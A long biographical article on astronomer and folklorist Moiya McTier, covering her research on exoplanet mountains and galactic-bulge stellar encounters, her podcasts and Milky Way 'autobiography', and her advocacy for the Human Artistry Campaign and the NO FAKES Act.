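# Moiya McTier: astronomer, folklorist and adviser to the Human Artistry Campaign

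## Training and research in folklore and astronomy

Moiya McTier is an American astronomer, folklorist and writer. She graduated from Harvard in 2016, earned a doctorate in astronomy at Columbia in 2021, and then left research to explain science to the public full time, through podcasts and a 2022 book written as the Milky Way's autobiography. Since 2023 she has also spoken for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of unions, trade bodies and artists' groups that wants governments to regulate generative AI in creators' interests. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video after being trained on a large body of existing works, and whether that training needs the permission of the works' owners is disputed. McTier's second book, *Mothers of Invention*, is a history of creativity. The Simons Foundation's short biography *Moiya McTier* gave its release date as August 2026.

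### Harvard and the thesis novel

McTier came to Harvard to study physics but did not enjoy her first physics class. She became interested in folklore and mythology, a small programme that Harvard Folklore & Mythology describes as the study of societies through their cultural documents, from epics and folktales to food and dress. Her mother urged her to try science again, and a friend got her into an astronomy course, according to *She followed her star*, a Harvard Gazette profile from the spring of her final year. McTier told Wolbrecht (2021), in *Meet Dr. Moiya McTier, astronomer, storyteller, and author*, that the professor persuaded her by promising free pizza every week. She could not choose between folklore and astronomy, so she studied both.

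In December 2015, McTier told Talkoff, for the student newspaper profile *Moiya A.S. McTier*, that folklore and astronomy were mostly separate interests, though one occasionally helped with the other. Folklore taught her to tell a story, a skill astronomers need because few people understand what they do. Astronomy gave her a different perspective on creation myths.

McTier's thesis had to combine folklore and astronomy. Faculty regarded the thesis as the cornerstone of the folklore degree, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Folk and Myth Breaks Harvard Mold* (2008), and for a long time it had to include research. In the 2012–13 academic year, the programme began letting some students submit a creative work on its own, initially as a pilot (The Harvard Crimson, 2012). McTier wrote a science fiction novel of about 60,000 words. Its setting was a planet from her own astronomy work, which orbits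 an M dwarf (a small, cool star) 600 light-years away. She based her alien characters' appearance on the planet's atmosphere and its relation to its star. This is an example of world-building, in which a writer designs a fictional world and works out the nature and cultures that would follow from its basic facts.

McTier started writing in July 2015 and handed in a first draft the following February. In March she checked for newer data to use in the next draft and found that the star was not a typical M dwarf. That meant the planet was probably bigger than she had thought, closer to its star, much hotter than Earth, and gaseous rather than rocky. She reasoned that the star probably had other planets, since most M dwarfs have three to five, so she moved the story to an invented rocky neighbour at a distance where water could stay liquid instead of rewriting the whole book. The inference was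 good enough for a novel, though a little shaky, since she had just learned that the star was atypical.

The Gazette presents this as a last-minute surprise, but McTier already knew in December that the planet was hot. She told Talkoff that she estimated its temperature at about 400 degrees Fahrenheit and would have to adjust either the atmosphere or, more likely, the life form. The March data probably showed that the planet was gaseous rather than rocky and even hotter than she had thought, so redesigning the aliens would no longer work. Talkoff also writes that McTier "identified" the planet, but the Gazette credits the Kepler Space Telescope with detecting it, so "studied" is safer.

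### Looking for mountains on other planets

At Columbia, McTier held a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. *Finding Mountains with Molehills* (McTier and Kipping, 2018), her best-known work from those years, sets out what it would take to tell from Earth whether a planet around another star has mountains. She wrote it with David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia.

Direct photographs are out of reach, because they would need to resolve details of about ten billionths of an arcsecond. Methods that detect a planet by its gravity carry no trace of its surface. That leaves the transit method, in which astronomers watch a star dim as a planet passes in front of it. The fraction of light that the planet blocks is the transit depth:

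depth = A / (πR²)

Here A is the area of the planet's silhouette and πR² is the area of the star's disc, where R is the star's radius. A perfectly smooth planet would block the same amount of light throughout the middle of the transit. As a planet with mountains rotates, peaks move in and out of its outline, which changes A and therefore the transit depth. This makes the measurements scatter slightly more than they would for a smooth planet.

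To estimate the size of the effect, McTier and Kipping imagined an Earth-sized planet that is perfectly smooth except for one block, as tall as Everest and as long as the Himalayas, running from north to south. Seen edge-on, the block is a strip about 9 kilometres high and 2,400 kilometres long, with an area of some 21,000 square kilometres. The Sun's disc covers about 1.5 trillion square kilometres, so the ratio is roughly 1 part in 100 million, the scatter McTier and Kipping give for a Sun-sized star. A star a tenth as wide has a disc with a hundredth of the area, so the same block produces 100 times more scatter, about 1 part in a million. For a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a dead star, which is about a hundredth as wide as the Sun, the scatter is another 100 times greater, at 1 part in 10,000.

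Real planets have more than one mountain range, so McTier and Kipping next defined a measure of overall roughness, "bumpiness", as the standard deviation of the distances from a planet's centre to every point on its surface. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on the planet's star or the observer, counted all the features together, and rated an Everest on Mercury, the smaller planet, as bumpier than an Everest on Earth. The bumpiness of Mars is about 2,977 metres, and a much coarser elevation map gave 2,948, so the measure hardly depends on the resolution of the data.

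They then took elevation maps of Mercury, Venus, Earth, the Moon and Mars, rotated each body in steps of one degree, computed its silhouette at every step and fitted a formula that converts scatter into bumpiness. Five bodies are a small sample for such a fit. Putting the paper's predicted scatter for Mars passing in front of an Earth-sized white dwarf back into the formula gives a bumpiness of about 2,400 metres, a fifth below the measured value. McTier and Kipping concede that the relation is not one-to-one and offer it as a first estimate.

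To estimate how long a detection would take, they chose the most favorable case, a planet like Mars orbiting a white dwarf about every 11 hours. Mars is the bumpiest body in the inner solar system. The scatter would be about 119 parts per million. They estimated that astronomers using Colossus or OWL, two proposed giant telescopes, could detect it in under 20 hours of observing, made up of about 400 two-minute transits. Those 400 orbits would take at least six months, and longer if daylight and clouds interrupted the observations.

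Nobody has built either telescope. The estimate also depends on the assumption that one white dwarf in ten has such a planet. If these planets are rarer, the nearest one will be farther away and fainter. Fewer than 1 in 100 of them would cross their star as seen from Earth, so at the assumed rate astronomers would need to survey about 1,500 white dwarfs to find one that does. Thick cloud or an ocean could hide the mountains. Some white dwarfs also flicker by more than the signal, but the flicker is periodic, and McTier and Kipping expected to be able to filter it out. They judged detection nearly impossible for Sun-like stars and M dwarfs, even with the new instruments.

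A positive result would give evidence about the planet's interior. Ranges like the Himalayas form when tectonic plates collide, and giant volcanoes like those on Mars need heat from below. A very smooth planet is less likely to have colliding plates or that heat, unless an ocean hides its uneven terrain.

### Close encounters in the galactic bulge

In the second paper, *8 in 10 Stars in the Milky Way Bulge Experience Stellar Encounters*, McTier, Kipping and Johnston (2020) estimated how often another star passes close enough to a bulge star to disturb any planets orbiting it. The bulge is the crowded, roughly spherical region of old stars at the centre of the Milky Way. Astronomers know very little about planets there, since most confirmed planets are close to the Sun.

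The bulge has about ten billion stars, too many to follow one by one. McTier and her co-authors simulated a million of them moving through a smooth model of the bulge's gravity and followed each for one full swing in and out from the centre, in 10,000 steps. At every step they asked how many other stars the moving star should expect to meet. Picture it dragging a hoop of radius h through space. In a time Δt, at a relative speed v, the hoop sweeps out a tube with a volume of πh²vΔt. Multiplying by ρ, the number of stars per unit of volume at that distance from the centre, gives the expected number of encounters within h, and adding up the steps gives the total for the orbit:

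encounters = Σ πh²vρΔt

As a check, they counted neighbours directly for 1,000 stars in a thinner simulation. The direct counts were typically 1.3 times the formula's estimates, and about 90% were within a factor of two of those estimates.

Distances are in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Neptune orbits at about 30 AU. Over a billion years, about 80% of bulge stars have more than one encounter within 1,000 AU, and half have more than 35 such encounters. About 35% have more than one within 100 AU, and fewer than 1 in 5,000 have one within 10 AU. The number falls steeply because the formula uses h², so a tenth of the distance gives a hundredth as many encounters. An earlier study by Jiménez-Torres and colleagues, which assumed circular orbits, put the peak at about 350 encounters within 200 AU over 4.5 billion years. The new method gives about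 360 under the same conditions.

The 80% in the title makes the danger to planets sound greater than it is. McTier and colleagues cite simulations by Bhandare and Pfalzner in which a star of equal mass passes at 1,000 AU and the disc of material around the other star stays bound, with its orbits largely unchanged. A passage at 100 AU strips away nearly 60% of the disc. The 35% is therefore a better guide to the danger, but mainly for planets on wide orbits, because most planets lost in simulated star clusters start more than 20 AU from their star. A planet at Earth's distance is less likely to be lost. However, dozens of mild disturbances might add up over a billion years, a possibility McTier and colleagues left for later work. Their model also ignores double stars, and it omits the gravity of the galaxy's disc and dark matter, so its rates for the outer bulge are lower limits.

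### The dissertation and the galactic habitable zone

The idea of a galactic habitable zone connects this work. The zone is the part of a galaxy where astronomers think planets suited to life are most likely to form and last. McTier was already interested in it as an undergraduate, when she told Talkoff that she was looking for "some perfect combination" of conditions in which life would go undisturbed. The Gazette reported that she meant to pursue the question at Columbia.

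McTier's plainest account of galactic habitability is a magazine article, McTier and Junquera (2019), *Habitable Worlds Require Prime Galactic Real Estate*. Crowded regions are dangerous because a supernova, an exploding star, would make planets within 50 light-years mostly uninhabitable. Regions poor in heavy elements lack the iron for planets and the carbon for life. A star's orbit also matters. The Sun follows a fairly circular path in the galaxy's disc and rarely crosses a spiral arm, while stars in the central bulge loop past one another on tangled orbits. The article cites an Australian team's estimate that the habitable zone, which includes the Sun, is a ring of stars 4 to 8 billion years old, between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre.

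In her Columbia dissertation, *Why Are We Here?*, McTier (2021) set out to constrain this zone for the Milky Way. The abstract starts with planets, then turns to the galaxy and the effect of stellar motion on habitability in different regions. Both papers fit that plan. Relief on a planet's surface is a clue to whether the planet is geologically active, and encounter rates are a clue to whether planetary systems can survive in a region, but neither is enough to define the zone's boundary.

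The chapter in between is about groups of stars that travel together. Stars move away from where they formed, so astronomers can't simply read a region's history from the stars in it now. McTier instead looked for related groups, using motions from Gaia, a European satellite that measures the positions and velocities of stars. She sorted the stars by velocity and, separately, by "actions", quantities that describe the shape of a star's orbit and stay nearly constant as it goes round.

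McTier sorted the stars with a Gaussian mixture model. Plotted by velocity, the stars form an uneven cloud of dots. The model treats this cloud as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clumps, and a computer adjusts the position, width and weight of each clump until the sum fits the dots as closely as possible. Each star then has a probability of belonging to each clump. She used a version called extreme deconvolution, which also accounts for each star's measurement error so that noisy data do not make the clumps look wider than they are.

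When she compared the groups with chemical data from a separate survey called GALAH, she found that velocities alone gave an incomplete picture of the groups and their origins, even after she added the actions. This is a reason for caution when using a star's motion to trace its birthplace. *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025) added stellar migration to detailed models of the galaxy's chemical history and found that it significantly raises the number of stars in the outer galaxy that could host habitable planets. The idea that the galaxy's habitable zone is a ring around the Sun's orbit therefore looks less secure than it did in 2019.

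### The machine-learning credential

CES's *Moiya McTier*, a speaker biography from the technology trade show, presents her as a writer and scientist who "used machine learning in her research" and is therefore "uniquely positioned" to understand AI's potential and its effect on artists. The biography does not name the method, but the mixture model is the best candidate. Textbooks class it as unsupervised machine learning, meaning that the computer finds groups in data that nobody has labelled. The two papers contain no closer match. The bulge study used a program that finds nearest neighbours quickly, but that is a search technique and does not involve learning.

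On that reading, the first half of the claim is fair, but the second half is overstated. A mixture model of stellar motions has perhaps a few hundred adjustable numbers, and a researcher can inspect every one, whereas large generative models have billions. The work also doesn't involve the dispute over permission, since Gaia releases its measurements for anyone to use. It shows that McTier understands how software extracts patterns from data, which many advocates do not, but it is not evidence of expertise in the systems her campaign wants regulated.

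### Two "firsts"

According to *Ask me anything*, a Physics World interview (Durrani, 2023), McTier was the first person at Harvard to major in both astrophysics and folklore, and in 2021 she became the first Black woman to get a PhD from Columbia's astronomy programme. Biographies of her usually include both firsts.

The claim that McTier was the first Harvard student to combine folklore and astrophysics in a degree is plausible. The folklore degree dates only from 1967 and had just seven seniors and eight juniors in 2008. That suggests a few hundred graduates in total by 2016, and it could easily be that nobody before her had paired it with astrophysics. However, the claim lacks confirmation from Harvard. The two student-era profiles call her combination unusual or stress how different the fields are, but neither calls it a first. The department's *Past Thesis Topics* lists selected titles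 without authors or joint subjects, so it can't confirm or refute the claim. Hachette Book Group's *Moiya McTier*, her publisher's note, broadens the claim to the first person "to study both astronomy and mythology", which nobody could check, since any student might have taken a course in each. It is more accurate to say that she is reportedly the first to combine the two as a degree.

The Gairdner Foundation's *Moiya McTier* and *Dr. Moiya McTier* (2023), an announcement from her speaker agency, WWSG, describe McTier as the first Black woman to earn a PhD in astrophysics from Columbia. They share a sentence almost word for word, so they count as one source. The claim applies only to Columbia's programme. Barbara Williams became the first African-American woman with a doctorate in astronomy in 1981, at the University of Maryland, according to Astrobites' *1981*. WWSG's *Moiya McTier Named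 Host of SETI Live* (2025) and *Moiya McTier AI Regulation Isn't Dead in D.C. But It's Close* omit "Black" and call McTier the first woman to earn the Columbia degree, which is wrong and contradicts the agency's 2023 announcement.

McTier has sounded more weary than proud when talking about being first. She told Wolbrecht that her only role model who looked like her was a fictional engineer on Star Trek. She also said she had expected academia to be a meritocracy but found that it favoured the privileged, and she named application fees, entrance exams and opaque hierarchies among the things that "pushed me out of the field". She said she found communicating science far more fulfilling than research, and by August 2021, four months after her doctorate, she was doing it full time.

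## Podcasts, video and a book told by the galaxy

McTier was already doing science communication when she gave up research to do it full time in 2021. Her podcast Exolore had been running since April 2020, and she had a book under way. She told Boissoneault, in *The Milky Way Speaks for Itself*, that she and her agent chose the Milky Way as its subject because she was already writing her dissertation about it. She works freelance, and in 2023 she described the job to Durrani as giving talks, hosting podcasts and writing books. She had also spent more than three years trying to get a television deal. Most people don't know what a science communicator is, so she compares herself to Bill Nye or Carl Sagan, who became famous explaining science on American television. By her estimate, the comparison works about 70% of the time.

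McTier told Durrani that the skill she uses most is deciding where to begin and end an explanation. She can insult the audience by starting too early or lose them by starting too far in. The right place depends on the subject. She told Boissoneault that she can explain planets around other stars in five minutes, since everyone lives on a planet, but needs ten for the evolution of a star.

### Exolore

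In a typical Exolore episode, McTier and her guests start from a physical fact about an imagined planet, then work out its environment, what could live there and what kind of society those creatures would have. The guests' fields sometimes match these steps. McTier (2020), in *Exolore*, lists a geophysicist, an evolutionary biologist and a political scientist as guests for "The World of Shiny Turtles", about a planet where volcanoes erupt every month. They came up with turtles that eat rock and have a mean sense of humour.

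"The World of Matriarchal Squid" starts with an ocean under a sheet of ice miles thick. McTier's episode notes give only this premise and the finished world, but she explained most of the physics connecting them when discussing Jupiter's moon Europa with Jonathan Van Ness on the podcast Getting Curious (2022). Gravity from neighbouring bodies repeatedly stretches and squeezes Europa, and the friction produces heat that keeps water liquid beneath the ice. An ocean like that would be too dark for plants that need sunlight, but its food chain could begin with chemosynthesis, in which organisms make food using energy from chemical reactions, as some do on Earth's sea floor.

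That is probably why the squid's world has vents, openings in the sea floor that would supply the chemicals. The underside of the ice is the ocean's second solid surface, and the squid climb it for sport, which McTier calls "inverted ice mountaineering". In squid society, females rule, courtship involves art, and anyone who crosses the rulers may have their head torn off and thrown to the vents.

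Ice and darkness don't imply squid, though. The squid probably came from Sarah McAnulty, a squid biologist on the panel, and the turtles from Thea Gessler, who studies sex determination in turtles. One guest on Multitude's *World of Migratory Wasps* (2021), about a planet without a magnetic field, was a wasp specialist. The starting fact rules out many worlds but leaves many others possible, and the panel picks one it knows something about. That is fine for fiction, where the aim is a consistent world, but it would be a poor way to predict real alien life. Sometimes the starting fact does more to explain the animal. In "The World of Giant Mudpuppies", several extra moons make the tides unpredictable, and an animal living on the shifting shoreline would benefit from being amphibious.

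McTier began some episodes with history or social values rather than physics. In 2020, "The World of Freedom" imagined history without slavery and colonialism, with a historian of the African diaspora on the panel. A 2024 episode started from justice and social cohesion and ended with clairvoyant cats who believe in universal basic income. In other episodes, she interviewed professional world-builders or reviewed existing worlds, such as the video game Splatoon. She also taught the method in an eight-session Atlas Obscura course, *Facts-Based Worldbuilding With Moiya McTier*.

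In September 2024 McTier finished building a fictional planet orbiting an M dwarf, the kind of star she had used in her thesis novel. The writer Isabel J. Kim joined her for an episode devoted to the planet's culture, and they made its inhabitants, the cube crabs, anxious chemistry enthusiasts. On 19 September she ended the show with a contest for the best Exolore world and an episode of statistics, according to the Exolore episode list.

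### Pale Blue Pod and Fate & Fabled

By then McTier had a second podcast, Pale Blue Pod, which began in early 2023 and is about astronomy for people who find the universe overwhelming. Multitude, the podcast collective that also carried Exolore, promised one topic a week in *Introducing Pale Blue Pod!* McTier's co-host was the comedian Corinne Caputo, a non-astronomer to whom she could explain things.

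In an early episode, which MyPodcastData dates to 27 February 2023, the two hosts told listeners that black holes are not vacuum cleaners. McTier had made the same point to Van Ness with a thought experiment. If the Sun became a black hole but kept its mass, Earth would freeze but stay in the same orbit, because the pull on Earth depends on the Sun's mass and distance, and neither would have changed.

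By February 2025 McTier was bringing in guest co-hosts on *Pale Blue Pod*. According to the episode notes, an actor joined her for an episode on the Voyager spacecraft, and a writer listened to her account of a big astronomy meeting. Some credits in MyPodcastData's *Pale Blue Pod* name McTier as the only host. Podstatus' *Pale Blue Pod* (2026) lists 181 episodes as of 30 March 2026.

McTier's video work for PBS, the American public broadcaster, draws on her training in folklore. She and Emily Zarka, who studies monsters in literature at Arizona State University, hosted *Fate & Fabled*, a series about ancient myths and why people told them. The episodes run for about ten minutes. One is about Persephone, the Greek goddess of spring and the underworld, and another is about why angels stopped being scary. TheTVDB lists 30 episodes in four seasons, from January 2022 to April 2024. Apple TV also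 credits McTier as a host, so her own biographies aren't the only source for her role.

### Talks, museums and Disney

McTier's biographies also credit her with hundreds of talks, which are harder to check. Queens Public Library's *Planets in the solar system* describes a talk she gave at a library in New York during an exhibition on exoplanets, and she discussed constellations and myth with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*. Her 2025 speaker note for the Astronomical Society of the Pacific covers a decade. Two hundred talks in that time would mean 20 a year, which is plausible for someone who does this for a living. But Hachette includes features on MSNBC and NPR among the talks, so the figure seems to cover more than lectures.

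Claims about McTier's museum work have grown over time. While she was still a doctoral student, Multitude announced that she was designing "an exhibit" for the New York Hall of Science, a museum in Queens. Hachette and the Gairdner Foundation refer to "exhibits" for the same museum, and the Simons Foundation refers to exhibits for "museums and art galleries". None of them names a specific exhibit. Like the others, Multitude isn't an independent source, because it was promoting her podcast, but its claim is the earliest and most modest.

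The evidence for her Disney work is even weaker. Hachette says she has consulted for Disney and PBS on "their fictional worlds", while the Gairdner Foundation says she consulted on "scientific themes in their projects". Only the Astronomical Society hints at a title, asking readers in its note whether they have seen the 2023 animated film *Wish*. These are all biographical blurbs, most likely based on text that McTier or her representatives supplied, and none of them gives her a film credit or explains what she did. The evidence for her PBS consulting, as distinct from her hosting, has the same limits. Writers can state her work on *Fate & Fabled* as fact, but it is safer to attribute the Disney work to her biographies.

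### The Milky Way as narrator

Grand Central published *The Milky Way: An Autobiography of Our Galaxy* in August 2022. According to *Astrophysicist Moiya McTier is the oracle of the Milky Way* (McTier, 2022), an essay in the galaxy's voice, a literary agent had found McTier after one of her talks. In the essay, the galaxy is the author, and McTier is the human it hired to type, check facts and handle the legal deals. The book has the same premise, with the galaxy telling its story because it is sick of being ignored. People used to look to it to know when to plant crops or avoid floods, but technology and light pollution have turned them away.

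The idea came partly from Ann Leckie's *The Raven Tower*, a fantasy novel whose narrator is a god in the form of a rock. McTier told Bartels, in *'The Milky Way' offers a light-hearted autobiography of our galaxy*, that she and her editor considered giving the galaxy the personality of a jock or an aristocrat before settling on one like a cat's. She told Boissoneault that the earlier voices didn't suit a galaxy that had spent most of its life alone, making stars and watching them fail.

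In Publishers Weekly's *Memoirs of a Galaxy* (2022), McTier said she first outlined the scientific points she wanted to cover, from the origin of the universe through the birth and death of stars to the galaxy's future, and then built the story around them. She changed the story when it needed something the science didn't support.

The chapters on astrophysics alternate with chapters on mythology. One myth is a Khoisan story from southern Africa about a girl who threw embers into the sky to light her way home. McTier also cites the Maya underworld as an example of people placing the road to the afterlife among the stars. She told Boissoneault that she wanted to give myths "the same legitimacy as science", but she doesn't mean that they are equally accurate. In her account, people explained the sky first with mythology, then with philosophy and now with science. The old stories helped people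 remember and live by astronomical patterns, so they count as steps towards an understanding that the galaxy, as narrator, thinks humans have only recently begun to reach.

### Neighbours and a black hole

Most of the characters are other galaxies. Larry and Sammy are the Large and Small Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near the Milky Way. Andromeda, the only neighbour of comparable size, is the Milky Way's love interest, and the two send each other stars as love notes. The romance follows the astronomy as McTier explained it to Van Ness. Gravity is pulling the two galaxies together. She expected them to meet in about 5 billion years, pass through each other a few times with hardly any stars colliding, and become one galaxy about 3 billion years after that.

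The book's villain is Sarge, the black hole at the galaxy's centre. McTier wrote the book during the pandemic, when she was depressed, and told Van Ness that Sarge stands for intrusive thoughts and everything a person hates about themselves. She wanted the metaphor to follow the science. A galaxy can't control its black hole, but a black hole with less material around it grows more slowly. The lesson is that people may not be able to remove such thoughts but can change what they surround themselves with. The metaphor departs from the physics here, since a real galaxy doesn't choose what falls into its black hole. McTier acknowledged this to Van Ness, saying that she had to give the galaxy some agency for the autobiography to work. A black hole can also stop its galaxy from forming stars, which astronomers call quenching. In the book, another galaxy is fighting that fate, and the Milky Way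 thinks about what dying would be like before it learns to live with Sarge.

### How the voice carries the science

*A New Tell-All Memoir Written By The Milky Way*, an excerpt from McTier's book printed by Science Friday, introduces the Local Group, the 50 or so galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way and Andromeda. The Milky Way, who narrates, calls most of the small galaxies bad neighbours who never bring anything to the cookout but still use up the gas. It says their buzzing makes it itch, and that astronomers can see its disc squirm in response. It sees no point in befriending them, asking, "Have you ever bared your soul to a bowl of hard candies?" Smaller galaxies take longer to eat, it says, but always lose in the end. When the Sagittarius dwarf galaxy came too close, the Milky Way tore it apart, scattered its stars in a long stream and kept its gas to snack on.

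The itch stands for a real effect, in which the gravity of small galaxies ripples the Milky Way's disc. The torn-up dwarf galaxy is an example of tidal stripping. Gravity weakens with distance, so the Milky Way pulls harder on the near side of a small galaxy than on the far side. If the difference is greater than the pull of the small galaxy's own gravity on its stars, the stars drift away along its orbit.

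The candy joke explains the least obvious point, why small galaxies last longer. A heavy galaxy moving through the Milky Way's outskirts gathers a wake of stars and dark matter behind it, and the wake's gravity slows the galaxy until it spirals in. A light galaxy creates a weaker wake and can keep orbiting for much longer. McTier says only that it is hard to get a good gravitational hold on something with so little mass. This leaves out the mechanism, but the reader learns the right result, and the hard candy, small and slow to finish, makes it easy to remember.

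The same excerpt turns some history into an insult. Charles Messier, an eighteenth-century comet hunter, kept a list of fuzzy objects that got in his way, and the galaxy Triangulum is number 33 on it, which the narrator finds hilarious. (The excerpt also gives Triangulum's number in another catalogue as NGC 958. It is NGC 598.)

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the galaxy's narration. In Science News' *‘The Milky Way’ wants you to get to know your home*, Lisa Grossman wrote that the premise could have been a gimmick, but that McTier made the metaphors work and kept the science accurate. She also praised the book for explaining things many popular books skip, such as what a spectrum is. An anonymous critic in Publishers Weekly's *The Milky Way* (2022) called the narrator "authoritative, funny, and moving". In *If the Milky Way could talk, what would it say?*, Cullen (2023)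 wrote that readers hardly notice how much they are being taught.

In her BookBrowse review, *The Milky Way by Moiya McTier*, Erin Lyndal Martin was sceptical of the book's constant digs at human ignorance until the tone grew more vulnerable, but she found it thorough and easy to read. Her review describes dark matter as pushing the galaxy's expansion, which seems to confuse it with dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe. That may be her mistake rather than the book's.

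Brian Clegg, reviewing *The Milky Way* for Pop Science Books, gave it four stars but had to suppress a "cringe reflex". He found the voice slightly condescending for adults and wondered why a galaxy would call people filthy when they are part of it. His more serious complaint was that readers may not know which of the narrator's claims are scientific fact. For instance, the narrator boasts of being the greatest galaxy ever, but the Milky Way is neither the largest nor the one with the most stars. Clegg also found McTier's arguments against MOND, a theory that changes the law of gravity instead of adding dark matter, weak.

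McTier has the galaxy promise not to reveal anything astronomers don't already know. Cullen approved of the result, since the book describes current theories without treating unproven ones as settled. But the promise strains the fiction. The Space Review's *The Milky Way* pointed out that a galaxy should know what its own dark matter is, so the narrator has to refuse to tell. The same review called the galaxy "a little bit of a jerk" and predicted that some readers would find it grating.

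The rule doesn't cover boasts, and Clegg has a point about those. In the Science Friday excerpt, the narrator admits that Andromeda may be the larger galaxy. But McTier, speaking as herself, told Van Ness that the Milky Way was the biggest and strongest in the Local Group, then called it and Andromeda equal partners. If the narrator's boasts can slip into McTier's own explanations, some readers will probably take them for fact.

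### Why a galaxy?

McTier had the galaxy tell its own story partly because there were already many books about the Milky Way, and she told Boissoneault that the galaxy itself seemed the best narrator for another. She also told Bartels that it would be less intimidating than physicists such as Brian Greene. The approach worked for some readers, but others objected to being talked down to.

Her main reason was to change readers' perspective. She told Bartels she would rather they kept a new way of seeing themselves than a few facts. She compared it to the overview effect, the feeling astronauts report when they see the whole Earth at once, and thought it would help people be nicer to each other. When Bartels remarked that this was a little ironic given how the galaxy talks, McTier answered that it was "tough love". She told Boissoneault that thinking on the galaxy's scale, which she also did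 in her research, makes her "less of a jerk". She was describing her own experience, and it is unclear whether a rude galaxy has the same effect on readers.

In March 2024 McTier told Exolore's listeners that her second book, a history of invention, would also have nonhuman narrators, the Greek Muses.

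## Speaking for the Human Artistry Campaign

In the summer of 2023, while McTier was still making Exolore and Pale Blue Pod, the Human Artistry Campaign hired her to speak for it about generative AI. The coalition's members had launched it on 16 March that year at South by Southwest, a festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas.

The launch announcement, RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), claims more than 40 member groups and names 45. (The RIAA, or Recording Industry Association of America, is the trade body of the US record labels.) Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA and over 30 other groups launch AI campaign* names only 35, probably because it worked from an earlier list. The members agreed on seven principles:

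1. Technology has long helped people express themselves, and AI can too.
2. Works made by humans will remain essential.
3. Anyone who uses copyrighted works, or performers' voices and likenesses, needs permission.
4. Governments should not create new copyright exemptions for AI developers.
5. Copyright should protect only what humans create.
6. Developers should record which works they use, and purely AI-made content should carry a label.
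7. Creators need a seat at the table when governments make AI policy.

The campaign doesn't oppose AI itself. According to TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*, an admiring column about McTier's appointment, within months it had admitted BandLab, a music technology company that uses AI, and grown to 150 members in 33 countries. In April 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign (2025) counted more than 180 organisations in 34 countries, and McTier's speaker agency, WWSG, gave about the same number in 2026, so most of the growth came in the first few months.

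### Artists and owners in one coalition

About 30 of the 45 founding members come from music, and from different sides of the business. SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, and the American Federation of Musicians represent performers. The RIAA and its British and international counterparts represent record labels, which often own the recordings those performers make. The coalition also includes trade bodies for music publishers, book publishers, news companies, photographers and illustrators, as well as the players' unions of three professional sports.

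Performers and labels both want AI companies to get permission first and pay, but they also bargain against each other. At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group, thanked SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, for leading the union's recent talks with the labels, which had covered AI. Tech Policy Press published the hearing transcript as Iyer's *US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on "The NO FAKES ACT"* (2024).

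The interests of performers and copyright owners could diverge under the third principle. It requires an AI company to get a performer's consent before using their voice or likeness, but to get a licence from the copyright owner, often a label, before training on a recording. If a singer's contract allowed it, a label could therefore license the singer's recordings for training without asking the singer and still comply with the principle. The fifth principle requires that human creators be paid, but none of the seven specifies how an owner should divide an AI company's licence fee with the artist.

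TheWrap reports that the coalition decides by consensus, so in principle the campaign takes a position only when unions and labels agree on it. That makes McTier a reasonable spokesperson for the demands they share, but in that role she probably has little to say about disputes between them. The coalition's members are organisations, so artists have a say only through the groups that represent them. The Writers Guild of America, whose members were on strike partly over AI, had not joined when McTier was hired. The major film studios had not joined either, and TheWrap says they refused to sign the principles.

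### Explainer, adviser or lobbyist

TheWrap calls McTier the campaign's "explainer-in-chief". The campaign had no chief executive or executive director, and the column argues that she suited the role because she works in several media herself. Her book, podcasts and videos gave her some stake in publishing, audio and television without tying her to any one industry. That probably helped in a coalition whose early members came mostly from music. (The column also calls her a "folk artist", presumably a slip for folklorist.)

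Hollywood's actors were on strike too, and the campaign supported both unions. McTier told TheWrap that she knew nothing of the unions' private talks with the studios, but she criticized Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, for calling the strikers unrealistic. She said that "he is the one being unreasonable", since he would have no job without the people who make films. The campaign asks for the "three Cs" of consent, compensation and credit. In July the studios' negotiating body had accepted that using a performer's likeness to generate a new performance requires the first two.

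By April 2024 McTier's title was senior advisor. The campaign also used that title in its statements in 2025 and 2026, so it is the safest one to use. WWSG calls her the campaign's "lead spokesperson and lobbyist". "Lead spokesperson" fits her public work, but "lobbyist" is harder to check because it has a legal meaning in the United States. Paid advocates who contact federal officials and spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying generally have to register publicly. WWSG doesn't say whether McTier is registered. She meets members of Congress to argue for legislation, which is lobbying in the everyday sense.

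TheWrap also says that McTier had "recently testified" before a bipartisan group of politicians. Testifying to Congress normally means appearing as a witness at a formal hearing, but the column gives no committee, date or subject. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and copyright that summer, so the timing doesn't rule out formal testimony. However, WWSG, the agency that promotes her as a speaker, mentions only time spent with members of Congress on Capitol Hill, and it would have good reason to mention formal testimony. A briefing or a private meeting seems more likely, so "spoke to members of Congress" is the safer wording.

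### McTier and the NO FAKES Act

The campaign's aims when McTier joined included a federal right of publicity, which would let people control how others use their voice and image. In October 2023 four senators released a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act, to create such a right for digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of real people. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat and the bill's lead sponsor, told the April 2024 hearing that many state laws protect celebrities who earn money from their image but leave ordinary people without a remedy.

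Shortly before that hearing, McTier discussed the bill on SAG-AFTRA's podcast with its host, Crabtree-Ireland, and Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA. Crabtree-Ireland then testified at the hearing, along with Kyncl, the singer FKA twigs and three others. McTier did not testify. Her documented role was to explain the issue to the public, while the unions and companies made the formal case to Congress.

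Her later contributions were written endorsements. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, she called it "an important step towards necessary protections". Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), the sponsors' announcement a year later, includes her statement that the bill "stands ready for passage". Both endorsements thank the sponsors by name and warn, in similar words, that realistic voice clones and deepfakes are becoming "more pervasive". They read like press-office texts, so they are better evidence of the campaign's position than of McTier's own thinking.

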